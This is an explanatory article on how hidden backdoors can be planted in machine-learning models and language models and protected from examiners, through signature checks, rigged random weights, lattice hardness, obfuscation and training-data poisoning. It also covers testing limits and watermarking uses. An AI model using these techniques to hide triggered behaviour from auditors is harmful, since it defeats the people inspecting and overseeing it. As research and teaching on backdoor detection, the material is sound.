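# Undetectable, unelicitable and unremovable: how strongly a hidden behavior can be protected in an AI model

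## Hidden behaviors, the people who plant them and the people who look for them

The builders of a machine-learning model choose its architecture, the layout of the computation. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside that layout, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the resulting function by hand. A backdoor is a behavior that somebody deliberately plants in a model and that appears only on certain inputs. On all other inputs, the model behaves like an honestly trained one. The early demonstrations involved images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign classifier that misread a stop sign when a simple visual mark was present. A language model with a backdoor can write code with a security hole when the prompt mentions a particular year.

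Large models have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what a model will do on an untested input, so a planted behavior can easily go unnoticed. It is harder to say how well the behavior can withstand people who are looking for it, and most of the exact answers come from cryptography.

### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that wants a classifier to approve or deny loan applications based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank pays an outside company, which the paper calls Snoogle, to train it. On delivery, the bank tests the classifier's accuracy on applications that it kept out of the training data, and the classifier passes. But Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any application, for instance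 in the last digits of the requested amount, gets the application approved. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would have refused.

The altered application is the trigger, the approval is the planted behavior, and the secret from which Snoogle works out the right alteration for each customer is the backdoor key. Formally, the planter has two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier $\tilde h$ and also returns a key $bk$. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a new input $x'$ such that

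$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where the two possible answers are $+1$ and $-1$, and $\gamma$ limits how far the input may move.

The bank's accuracy test misses all this because ordinary applicants almost never send a trigger by accident, so a random sample of applications almost certainly contains none. If one application in a billion were a trigger, a test on ten thousand applications would have about a one in 100,000 chance of including one.

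Models also have weaknesses that nobody planted. Researchers have long known that adversarial examples, inputs with slight, carefully chosen changes, can fool an honestly trained classifier. Reese and colleagues also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Anyone may discover and exploit these weaknesses, whereas a backdoor is meant to be usable only by whoever holds the key. Because either kind of weakness can make a model mishandle an input, an examiner can't conclude from one such failure that somebody planted the fault.

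### How a behavior gets into a model

Snoogle controlled all of training, but many planters control much less. Data poisoning needs the least access. The planter slips examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the desired answer, and the model learns that association along with its proper task. Developers pretrain language models (the first and broadest stage of training) on text from the public web, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, both study planters who have no other access. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, so a planter can also buy one of those domains after it expires and decide what later downloads from it will contain.

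*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of poisoned data. In the first, the planter's rule appears only in the labels, while in the second, the planter has optimized the inputs against a secret rule. The difference matters to a defender because if a model can learn a rule from labeled examples, the defender may be able to learn it too.

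Someone who runs a model's training can plant a hidden behavior by tampering with the randomness, without changing the data. Training usually starts from randomly drawn weights. A dishonest trainer can draw these weights from a rigged source and otherwise follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data. A bank that audited every step of the computation but not the random number generator would find nothing wrong.

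Anyone who can edit the finished model can skip training and write the behavior directly into the weights, or build it into the architecture, for example through a malicious version of a standard component. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) classifies both changes to the weights and changes to the training procedure as supply-chain attacks. Kaneko lists two more channels, which lie partly outside the model: a secret supplied with the input at run time, and an external service that the model consults.

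Intruders, employees and contractors like Snoogle are among the people who could use these routes. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorized entry to private models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and press reports described an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Neither case involved a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues report that they ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because they also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, and such a search would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

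Some people may have respectable motives for planting a hidden behavior. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer could use a backdoor to prove they trained the model, by producing an input that no one else could have made.

### What "hidden" leaves unsaid

The claim that a backdoor is hidden can be proved or refuted only if we specify what the examiner has access to, how much computation they can do, and what they are trying to achieve.

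An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access has the architecture and all the weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* connects these kinds of access to why an organization outsources training. A bank without experts hands over its data, takes whatever model comes back and tests its outputs. A bank that has experts but too few computers prescribes the architecture and training procedure, then inspects the weights.

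Papers use these terms differently, which can change what a result means. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, counts the training data and procedure as part of white-box access, applies the terms to attackers as well as defenders, and calls everything between the two extremes gray-box. Kaneko gives the white-box defender the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) and any other data the model needs to run. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the terms only to the examiner, and some of their white-box results hold even if the examiner also sees the training data.

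Almost everything here depends on limiting the examiner's computation. An examiner with unlimited time could try every possible key. For a key of 256 bits that means about $10^{77}$ attempts, and each extra bit doubles the number. Theorists therefore ask what an *efficient* examiner can do, one whose running time grows at most like a polynomial in the size $n$ of the problem. If the work grows like $n^3$, doubling $n$ multiplies it by eight, which is manageable. The planter has to be efficient too. This convention only concerns growth, so $n^{100}$ counts as efficient, and a theorem about all sufficiently large $n$ does not by itself establish how safe a bank's particular model is.

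As for what the examiner wants, there are five different goals:

- detect: decide whether the model contains a backdoor at all;
- elicit: find an input on which the planted behavior appears;
- reconstruct: recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers;
- remove: change the model so that the behavior no longer appears;
- recognize: decide, when an input arrives, whether it is a trigger.

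Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee achieving another. An engineer at the bank might find a block of computation in the file that a loan classifier shouldn't need, and still be unable to write an application that triggers it. Further training might remove a backdoor that nobody had noticed. An examiner who elicits and blocks one trigger gains little if the planter can make a new one for every customer, which is why Kaneko treats reconstruction as a separate goal. Recognition has an advantage the other goals lack, because the attacker sends the defender the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes a recognition defense for images that needs only black-box access.

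In practice, examiners combine these goals. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched the TrojAI program in 2019 to detect compromised models and added repairing them as a goal in 2022. Its teams mostly examined finished models, because an organization that gets a model from a vendor or a public repository often cannot see how it was trained. Some teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. Others tried to reconstruct a trigger from the model, using elicitation as a means of detection.

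### A guessing game

To define detection precisely, Goldwasser and colleagues use computational indistinguishability, a standard notion from cryptography that works like a game. A referee trains one model honestly and another with the planter's procedure, then tosses a fair coin to decide which one to give the examiner. The examiner may use any efficient method to examine the model and must then say which kind it is, which a blind guess would get right half the time.

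Let $A$ be the examiner's procedure, with output 1 meaning "backdoored", and let $h$ be the honest model. The examiner's advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|.$$

An examiner that answers "backdoored" for 51% of the backdoored models and 49% of the honest ones has an advantage of 0.02 and wins 51% of the games. The two kinds of model are indistinguishable if every efficient examiner's advantage is negligible, that is, if it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on as $n$ grows. Playing polynomially many rounds does not make such a small advantage useful. With black-box access, the examiner $A$ can only query the model, while white-box access gives it the model's complete description.

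The definition compares two training procedures, so asking whether a single file of weights is undetectable makes sense only relative to a specified honest procedure. A planter who can choose an unusual procedure as the honest one has an easier job, so it is worth checking which honest procedure any theorem of this type uses.

Nor does indistinguishability mean that the two procedures really produce the same thing. Quanta Magazine uses dice to explain this. A loaded die gives itself away after enough rolls, but mathematicians can construct pairs of probability distributions that differ in an important respect and are still extremely hard to tell apart. The difference is there, and finding it takes too long. (Statistical undetectability is the stronger case, in which the distributions lie so close together that even unlimited computation hardly helps.)

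### Three tools from cryptography

Most proofs in this area show that anyone who could defeat the backdoor's protection could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The tools below provide the hard problems and the ways of using them.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The textbook candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer can do this instantly, but recovering the primes from the product takes an ordinary computer far more work with any published method. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof that they do would settle the P versus NP question, which Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes as asking whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them.

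A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages and everyone else check the signatures. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. To sign a message, the signer uses the signing key to compute a string of bits, the signature, for that message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature is valid, but cannot efficiently forge one for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing. Such a scheme can be built from any one-way function. Snoogle can therefore put the verification key in a classifier and have it check whether an application carries a valid signature in its low-order digits. Reading that key out of the model does not help the bank sign anything.

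Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code no longer reveals how. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the version theorists use most, guarantees only that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographers believe it possible under well-founded assumptions, but that constructions based on it are still far too inefficient for practical use.

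All of this rests on assumptions about computational hardness, which can weaken. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had compromised no standardized cryptographic tool and that nobody expected them to. That expectation no longer held after December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Knodel rightly cautions that a weaker assumption does not always mean a broken system. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, welcomes the attacks, arguing that confidence in a scheme should come from the scrutiny it has survived.

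How a failed cryptographic assumption affects a backdoor depends on the assumption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack does not affect the general theorem that any one-way function yields signatures, and a planter could choose another scheme for the next model. But if Snoogle had used HAWK in the classifier it delivered to the bank, it could not go back and strengthen the backdoor's protection.

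## Undetectable by testing outputs

What the bank can learn from testing Snoogle's classifier depends on how common triggers are among the applications it tries. If a share $p$ of inputs are triggers, one random test misses them with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent tests all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of finding at least one trigger is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If one in every 10,000 inputs is a trigger, the bank needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. When a fraction $p$ of inputs are triggers, the chance that $N$ tests all miss them is $(1-p)^N$. For small $p$, this is close to $e^{-pN}$, which drops to 5% when $pN$ reaches about 3, so a tester needs roughly $3/p$ tests. By the same rule, after $N$ tests without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that triggers make up less than $3/N$ of ordinary applications.

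Snoogle chooses $p$, the chance that a random test input contains a trigger, so it can make triggers too rare for the bank to find by random testing. If a trigger must contain one particular string of 128 random bits, $p$ is $2^{-128}$, and a billion random tests have about a 3 in $10^{30}$ chance of finding a trigger. A 95% chance would take about $10^{39}$ tests, or about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years at a billion tests per second.

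A tiny $p$ is also less reassuring than it looks, because it describes applications that arrive by chance, and Snoogle's customers send triggers on purpose. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out more generally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that almost never occur in training can become much more likely when an adversary chooses them.

Testing outputs is less reliable for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A language model also usually samples its answer at random, so the same query can produce many safe answers before a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after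 10,000 or more samples.

Testers can sometimes estimate the risk of failures that don't appear in their sample. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This works if the likelihood of failure varies gradually across queries, so that the worst queries in a small sample indicate how much worse others might be. It doesn't work for a backdoor that responds only to an exact string, because every input without the string gets an honest answer and so provides no trend to extend.

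Wu and Hilton tried to estimate probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ with only 65,536 runs of a small language model. Their better methods beat random sampling, but they use the model's internals, which a black-box examiner doesn't have. One group of methods also has to find inputs that produce the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest targets this search often finds none, so the estimate is zero.

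### An examiner who chooses the questions

Random testing is a weak form of examination anyway. A competent examiner picks inputs deliberately, studies the answers and lets them guide the next choice. The definition of black-box undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues use allows for all of this. It is the guessing game again, now with black-box access only. Write $A^{h}$ for an examiner $A$ with that kind of access to the model $h$. Let $h_n$ come from the honest procedure, Train, and $\tilde h_n$ from the planter's procedure, Backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution and every efficient $A$,

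$$\bigl|\Pr[A^{h_n}(1^n)=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h_n}(1^n)=1]\bigr| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The right-hand side stands for a negligible quantity. The planter sets the security parameter $n$. A larger $n$ makes the backdoor more secure but takes up more room in the input. The $1^n$ in the formula only gives the examiner the value of $n$, which determines how much time counts as efficient. Each query takes time, so the limit on the examiner's time also limits the number of queries.

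The guarantee covers "every efficient $A$", including tests that nobody has invented yet, so a better test suite can't help. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker guarantee, against examiners who see only averages over the data, such as the model's average error. A bank that looks only at an accuracy score is one such examiner.

The definition covers only the models' answers. If the two models differ in response time or memory use, the theorem does not rule out an examiner telling them apart by measuring these.

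### A check that only the key holder can pass

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple construction that uses no cryptography. The planter divides the numbers that make up an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits, one per group. The model checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all $n$ groups match, the model gives the planted answer; otherwise it gives the original one. If the secret is chosen at random, any given input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, but the planter can make any input match by flipping at most one sign in each group. The sign of one further number selects the planted answer.

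Choosing questions cleverly doesn't help the examiner. Until the first match, the examiner gets the same answers the original model would give, and so sends the same inputs they would have sent to the original. They chose those inputs without knowing the secret, so the chance that at least one of $q$ queries matches is at most $q/2^n$. The simple construction is therefore already black-box undetectable.

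It does need a large $n$. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a toy version they built for teaching. Its checksum can take only 256 values. Thirteen ordinary test points matched the secret value, 113, by accident and got the wrong label. If the values were equally common, about 770 random tests would give a 95% chance of at least one match.

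The larger flaw is that the secret is easy to steal. Anyone who reads the network, or collects enough triggers, can work out the rule and start a rival profile-cleaning service. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. They treat each input as three parts, $(w, y, \sigma)$: the bulk of the input $w$, one bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ in the place where a signature would go. The backdoored model contains the verification key $vk$ and works as follows:

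$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \text{ under } vk,\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To get a customer approved, Snoogle sets $y$ to the value that means approval, signs $(w,y)$ with the signing key and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the application. Since the signature covers $w$, it would be invalid if the customer copied it into a friend's application.

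Suppose some efficient examiner could tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ by asking questions. The two models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so the examiner must, with more than negligible probability, send an input that has one. A forger with only the verification key could then build the backdoored model, run the examiner on it and watch the queries for a valid signature. Such a signature would be a forgery, which a secure signature scheme rules out. So although the models differ on an enormous number of inputs, an efficient examiner has only a negligible chance of finding one.

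The resulting theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. Under that assumption, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that seeing some triggers does not help anyone make a new one. Because this holds for every training procedure, the result does not depend on which honest baseline is chosen. The bank can name any procedure, and Snoogle can follow it faithfully and add the check afterwards.

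The assumption is about as mild as any in the field. According to Quanta Magazine, undetectability holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. The assumption is stronger than the planter needs to defeat tests of outputs alone, as the checksum shows. Signatures add protection against people who know more than a black-box examiner does. Even someone who has read the verification key out of the model cannot find an input on which the two models disagree.

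### Why a good test score is no evidence

High accuracy on fresh applications is not evidence that Snoogle's classifier is free of an undetectable backdoor. An efficient examiner can measure accuracy, so if backdoored models were measurably less accurate than honestly trained ones, the examiner could tell them apart. Whenever Train produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable Backdoor must therefore produce them too, and triggers can make up only a vanishing share of ordinary inputs.

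If a test result is equally likely from an honest and a dishonest contractor, it should not change the bank's view of which one it hired. A bank that saw a one in fifty chance of a backdoor of this kind before testing should see the same chance after a perfect score. A perfect score does make a carelessly planted backdoor less likely, since careless changes can damage the model and a careless trigger can turn up by accident.

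Testing for robustness doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The bank could ask for a training method that guarantees that no slight change to an application flips the decision, and then search for such changes itself. The search would find none in a model without a backdoor, and none in the backdoored model, even though a slight change to any application can trigger the backdoor there.

### Signatures hidden in pictures

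Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels, where the eye cannot see the change. A decoder extracts both from each incoming image, and a separate program verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the program changes the classifier's output so that a wrong label ranks first.

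They tested this on two standard image collections: CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and the larger ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 images with hidden data, a clean classifier was right 92.29% of the time. The backdoored classifier scored the same when the data was at the wrong pixel locations, but only 0.80% when it was at the right ones. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 80.11%, 80.11% and 1.03%. An examiner without the signing key would see only the high scores.

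The experiments also show two practical limits that the theorem leaves out. The first is that the input must have room for a signature. A signature under the common scheme Ed25519 takes 512 bits and fits easily into the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, needs 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) and does not fit, so Ngo and colleagues used it only on ImageNet. Even the shorter signature would take about 154 decimal digits, too many to hide in the last digits of a loan amount. A real Snoogle would need an application form with more space, such as one with a scanned document attached.

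The other limit is that decoding is slow. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, it took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification by a small network. The decoder has to process every image, whether or not it contains a signature, so a customer who timed the answers might well become suspicious. Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding methods and parallel computation to reduce the delay, which is already smaller relative to classification time for larger networks.

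### Backdoors that protect the owner

A model's owner can use the same mechanism to prove that a rival's service runs a stolen copy. Ngo and colleagues prepare 100 trigger images of handwritten digits, which are unrelated to the model's task, and use a secret key to assign each one an arbitrary label. An auditor then queries the suspect service with the images and their signatures. With valid signatures, the marked model gave the assigned label every time. Without them, it did so for 14% of the images on CIFAR-10 and for none on ImageNet. Further training of the classifier does not weaken the check, because the check is separate from the classifier's weights.

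They adapt the design for two other purposes. In one, the model works only for authorized users. Without a valid key, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 92.26% to 9.91%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. In the other, the owner gives each of 100 users a copy with its own set of trigger labels, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its user. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly, and no copy matched another user's labels on more than 23% of the CIFAR-10 triggers or 2% of the ImageNet ones.

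An ownership test needs a safeguard against false claims, because anyone could query someone else's model on odd inputs, record the answers and present them as a secret watermark. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), a study of a different kind of classifier, the owner therefore commits to the triggers before release, for example by publishing a timestamped cryptographic hash of the key that generates them.

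For language models, *Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes a simpler mark, in which a secret phrase makes the model reply with a fixed statement of who built it. The model learns the phrase from examples, with no signature involved. Such a mark is hard to find by random testing if the phrase is long enough, but anyone who sees the phrase can use it.

### What happens when someone opens the file

Ngo and colleagues assume that everyone except the owner and the auditor has only black-box access. This assumption conflicts with the theft they want to prove, in which a thief obtains the model through malware or an insider. Such a thief has the model file, where the signature check is a separate block, and anyone who recognizes the block can remove it.

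The original construction has the same gap. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that they make no effort to hide the check from someone who examines the model's insides. Michael Kim, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the check might be ordinary code that amounts to "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different." An engineer at the bank could find such a check in an afternoon by reading the code.

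A planter could try to make the check blend in. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with certain signature schemes the check fits into a network only four layers deep, so it can run alongside a deeper original network without adding layers. The result would look more like a product of ordinary training, but they could not prove that it would fool an examiner. Program obfuscation might turn the check into unreadable code. Quanta Magazine notes that such code might still look suspicious but would give the trainer plausible deniability. The known guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation are too weak to make the backdoor undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

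Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* why a backdoor is harder to hide from an examiner who has the model's weights. The planter can put any rule inside the model if the examiner sees only its answers, but once the examiner has the weights, every one of them has to look as if honest training had produced it.

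## Undetectable even with the weights open

Once the bank can read the model's weights, Snoogle needs its backdoor to be white-box undetectable. A backdoor is white-box undetectable, with respect to the honest procedure Train, if no efficient examiner who receives the model's complete description wins the guessing game noticeably more than half the time. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is also black-box undetectable.

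The words "with respect to Train" matter far more here than for tests of outputs. If Train involves no randomness and the bank has the training data, there is exactly one honest file, and the bank can in principle repeat the training and reject any file that differs. No backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to such a procedure. The planter needs honest training to have many possible results, so that a doctored file can pass for one of them. The signature backdoor worked for every training procedure, but Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, consider an equally general white-box result unlikely.

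A pre-trained model from a public repository raises a related problem. It is one file, and nobody can write down the probability distribution its weights came from, so somebody first has to supply a distribution of honest models. Much of the disagreement about recent results is about whether that distribution is reasonable.

### Rigged random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues chose a training method in which randomness does much of the work. In a random Fourier features network, the trainer draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random and never changes them. Training only fits the output weights $w_i$. The classifier is

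$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where each $g_i$ is a vector of independent draws from the normal distribution (the bell curve), $b_i$ is a random offset, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The planter therefore picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ lies very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input moves every angle by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every term in the sum and therefore the decision. This works for any output weights, so Snoogle can run the agreed training on the agreed data and rig only the random numbers.

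The rigged vectors lie near a stack of thin, evenly spaced parallel sheets, called "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew the direction of $k$ could look along it and see the gaps. From other directions, the cloud of vectors looks like an ordinary Gaussian one. Telling this cloud from an ordinary Gaussian one is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a 2021 proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang that CLWE is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The task is to find a grid point close to the origin, given a skewed description of the grid, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general in hundreds of dimensions. The proof shows that a method for solving random CLWE instances would yield a method for every lattice, including the hardest.

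An efficient detector for this backdoor would therefore solve a problem that cryptographers have worked on for decades. Standard detectors that look for directions of unusual variation fail. Getting the training data and random numbers from Snoogle doesn't help either, because Snoogle rigged those numbers to look random. The backdoor is undetectable only to examiners with limited computing time, though. A moderate number of vectors contains enough information to tell the two clouds apart, and an examiner with unlimited time could do so.

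The construction also loses the non-replicability that signatures provided. The triggered input is always $x+k$, with the same $k$, so a rival who sees one application before and after treatment can subtract one from the other to recover $k$ and use it to trigger the backdoor with other applications. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure admits a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. An outsider can also find adversarial examples stronger than the ones this key provides, which is a weakness relevant to elicitation.

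### The same idea with a different hard problem

Modern networks use ReLUs more often than cosines. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. The network adds up the ReLUs' outputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

Here the planter picks a secret direction $\nu$ with only a few nonzero entries and draws the hidden weights from $\mathcal N(0, I+\theta\nu\nu^{\top})$ instead of $\mathcal N(0,I)$. The weights then vary slightly more along $\nu$, by an amount set by $\theta$. Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to an input spreads out the values that reach the ReLUs. Since the ReLUs set negative values to zero, a wider spread raises the sum of their outputs and can push it over the threshold.

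To detect this, an examiner has to decide whether a collection of vectors has extra variance along some unknown sparse direction, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The planter keeps the extra variance too small to show up in a routine analysis of the weights. The examiner could still try every small set of coordinates, but there are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 coordinates out of 1,000. The belief that no shortcut exists rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the network, nobody knows an efficient way to tell that it is there.

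The guarantee is weaker than the usual one in cryptography. The examiner's advantage shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but no proof shows that it becomes negligible in the technical sense.

Both constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Ordinary deep networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts all of them and could easily destroy the structure on which the backdoor depends. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems fair because it shows that white-box access is not always enough to detect a backdoor, but does not cover the networks that people deploy.

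### Closeness that unlimited computation barely reveals

An examiner with enough time could find the sheets or the spike in those networks. Bogdanov and colleagues planted a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited time has little chance of noticing. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by an $m\times n$ matrix of independent normal draws, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Training never changes this matrix.
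- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If they stretch some pairs of points $\beta$ times as much as others, the network has distortion $\beta$, and $\beta$ has to stay bounded.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values 0 to 255 in an image.

Random compression of this kind is a respectable technique, because it shortens the data while approximately keeping the distances between points.

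The planter picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and draws each row of the matrix $A$ so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. Then $A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$. The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, and they can't amplify the small difference much.

So this backdoor produces nearly the same output for two distant inputs, $x$ and $x+z$, which differ in every one of their $n$ numbers. This is the reverse of Snoogle's trick, and it would not turn a refusal into an approval. It could do harm in a system that compares inputs, such as one that decides whether two photographs match.

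To measure how well the planter has hidden the change, Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage that any examiner could achieve in the guessing game, however much computation they used. For the complete descriptions of the honest and backdoored networks it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. It holds because any honest matrix happens to send some vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s close to zero, and the planter's procedure merely favors matrices that have more of them. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, that number varies so little from one honest matrix to the next that the bias is slight.

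With $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the distance is about 0.1, which would let the best possible examiner win 55% of the games. That advantage is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple, efficient test comes close to the limit. The examiner adds up the squares of the matrix's entries. For an honest matrix of this size the sum averages 1,000,000, and for a backdoored one about 999,900, because the planter has removed almost all variation in one direction from each of the 100 rows. The sum typically fluctuates by about 1,400, so on a single model the test has an advantage of only about 0.03. A repository with some 2,200 models from the same dishonest trainer, each with its own backdoor, could average the sums and bring both kinds of error down to about 5%, but the bank has only one classifier to test.

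### What the key is worth

A perfectly hidden backdoor gives its owner no advantage if anyone can produce the same effect without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider with all the weights can achieve between two different inputs they choose. The denominator is the largest output distance between any $x$ and its partner $x+z$. A strength above one means that the key holder can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are closer together than any efficient outsider can achieve.

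Assuming that lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

again without logarithmic factors. For $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the numerator is $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000. That leaves a strength of about $10^{27}$ divided by the distortion of the later layers. More compression helps the planter twice, since it makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

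The distortion can grow quickly with depth and cancel out that number. A common building block, the leaky ReLU, multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so each layer of them can multiply the distortion by 100. With ten layers and otherwise ideal weights, the bound on the strength is still about $10^7$. With fourteen, it falls below one and guarantees nothing, although the real strength may be much higher.

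Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with $n=784$ and $m=256$. With a simple classifier on top, it reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for linear models, so the constraints don't rule out useful learning. But at that size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and the bound on the strength is far below one, so the theorem gives the planter hardly any protection. In a separate experiment on single layers with $n=100$, the planted vector produced outputs of length around $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. The planted vectors in that experiment were too extreme for the statistical guarantee to cover. It is plausible that no efficient test could expose them, but nobody has proved it.

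### Hiding among obfuscated models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend undetectable backdoors to a far wider range of networks by adding a step to the honest procedure. The honest trainer trains a model by any method, then obfuscates it before delivery. This involves converting the network into a logical circuit, applying indistinguishability obfuscation and converting the result back into a network. The dishonest trainer delivers an obfuscated model that contains a backdoor. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, no efficient examiner can tell the honest model from the backdoored one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the random-features backdoor.

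Goldwasser and colleagues had judged obfuscation too weak for white-box undetectability. The two results are compatible because an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones, and would go unnoticed only where honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have reason to do so, since readable weights can expose a company's methods and parts of its training data. Bogdanov and colleagues find such honest models contrived. The bank asked for the weights to inspect them, so it could refuse a model that someone had deliberately made unreadable.

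The result extends to language models if there is a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The work is entirely theoretical, and Kalavasis and colleagues did not build such a model.

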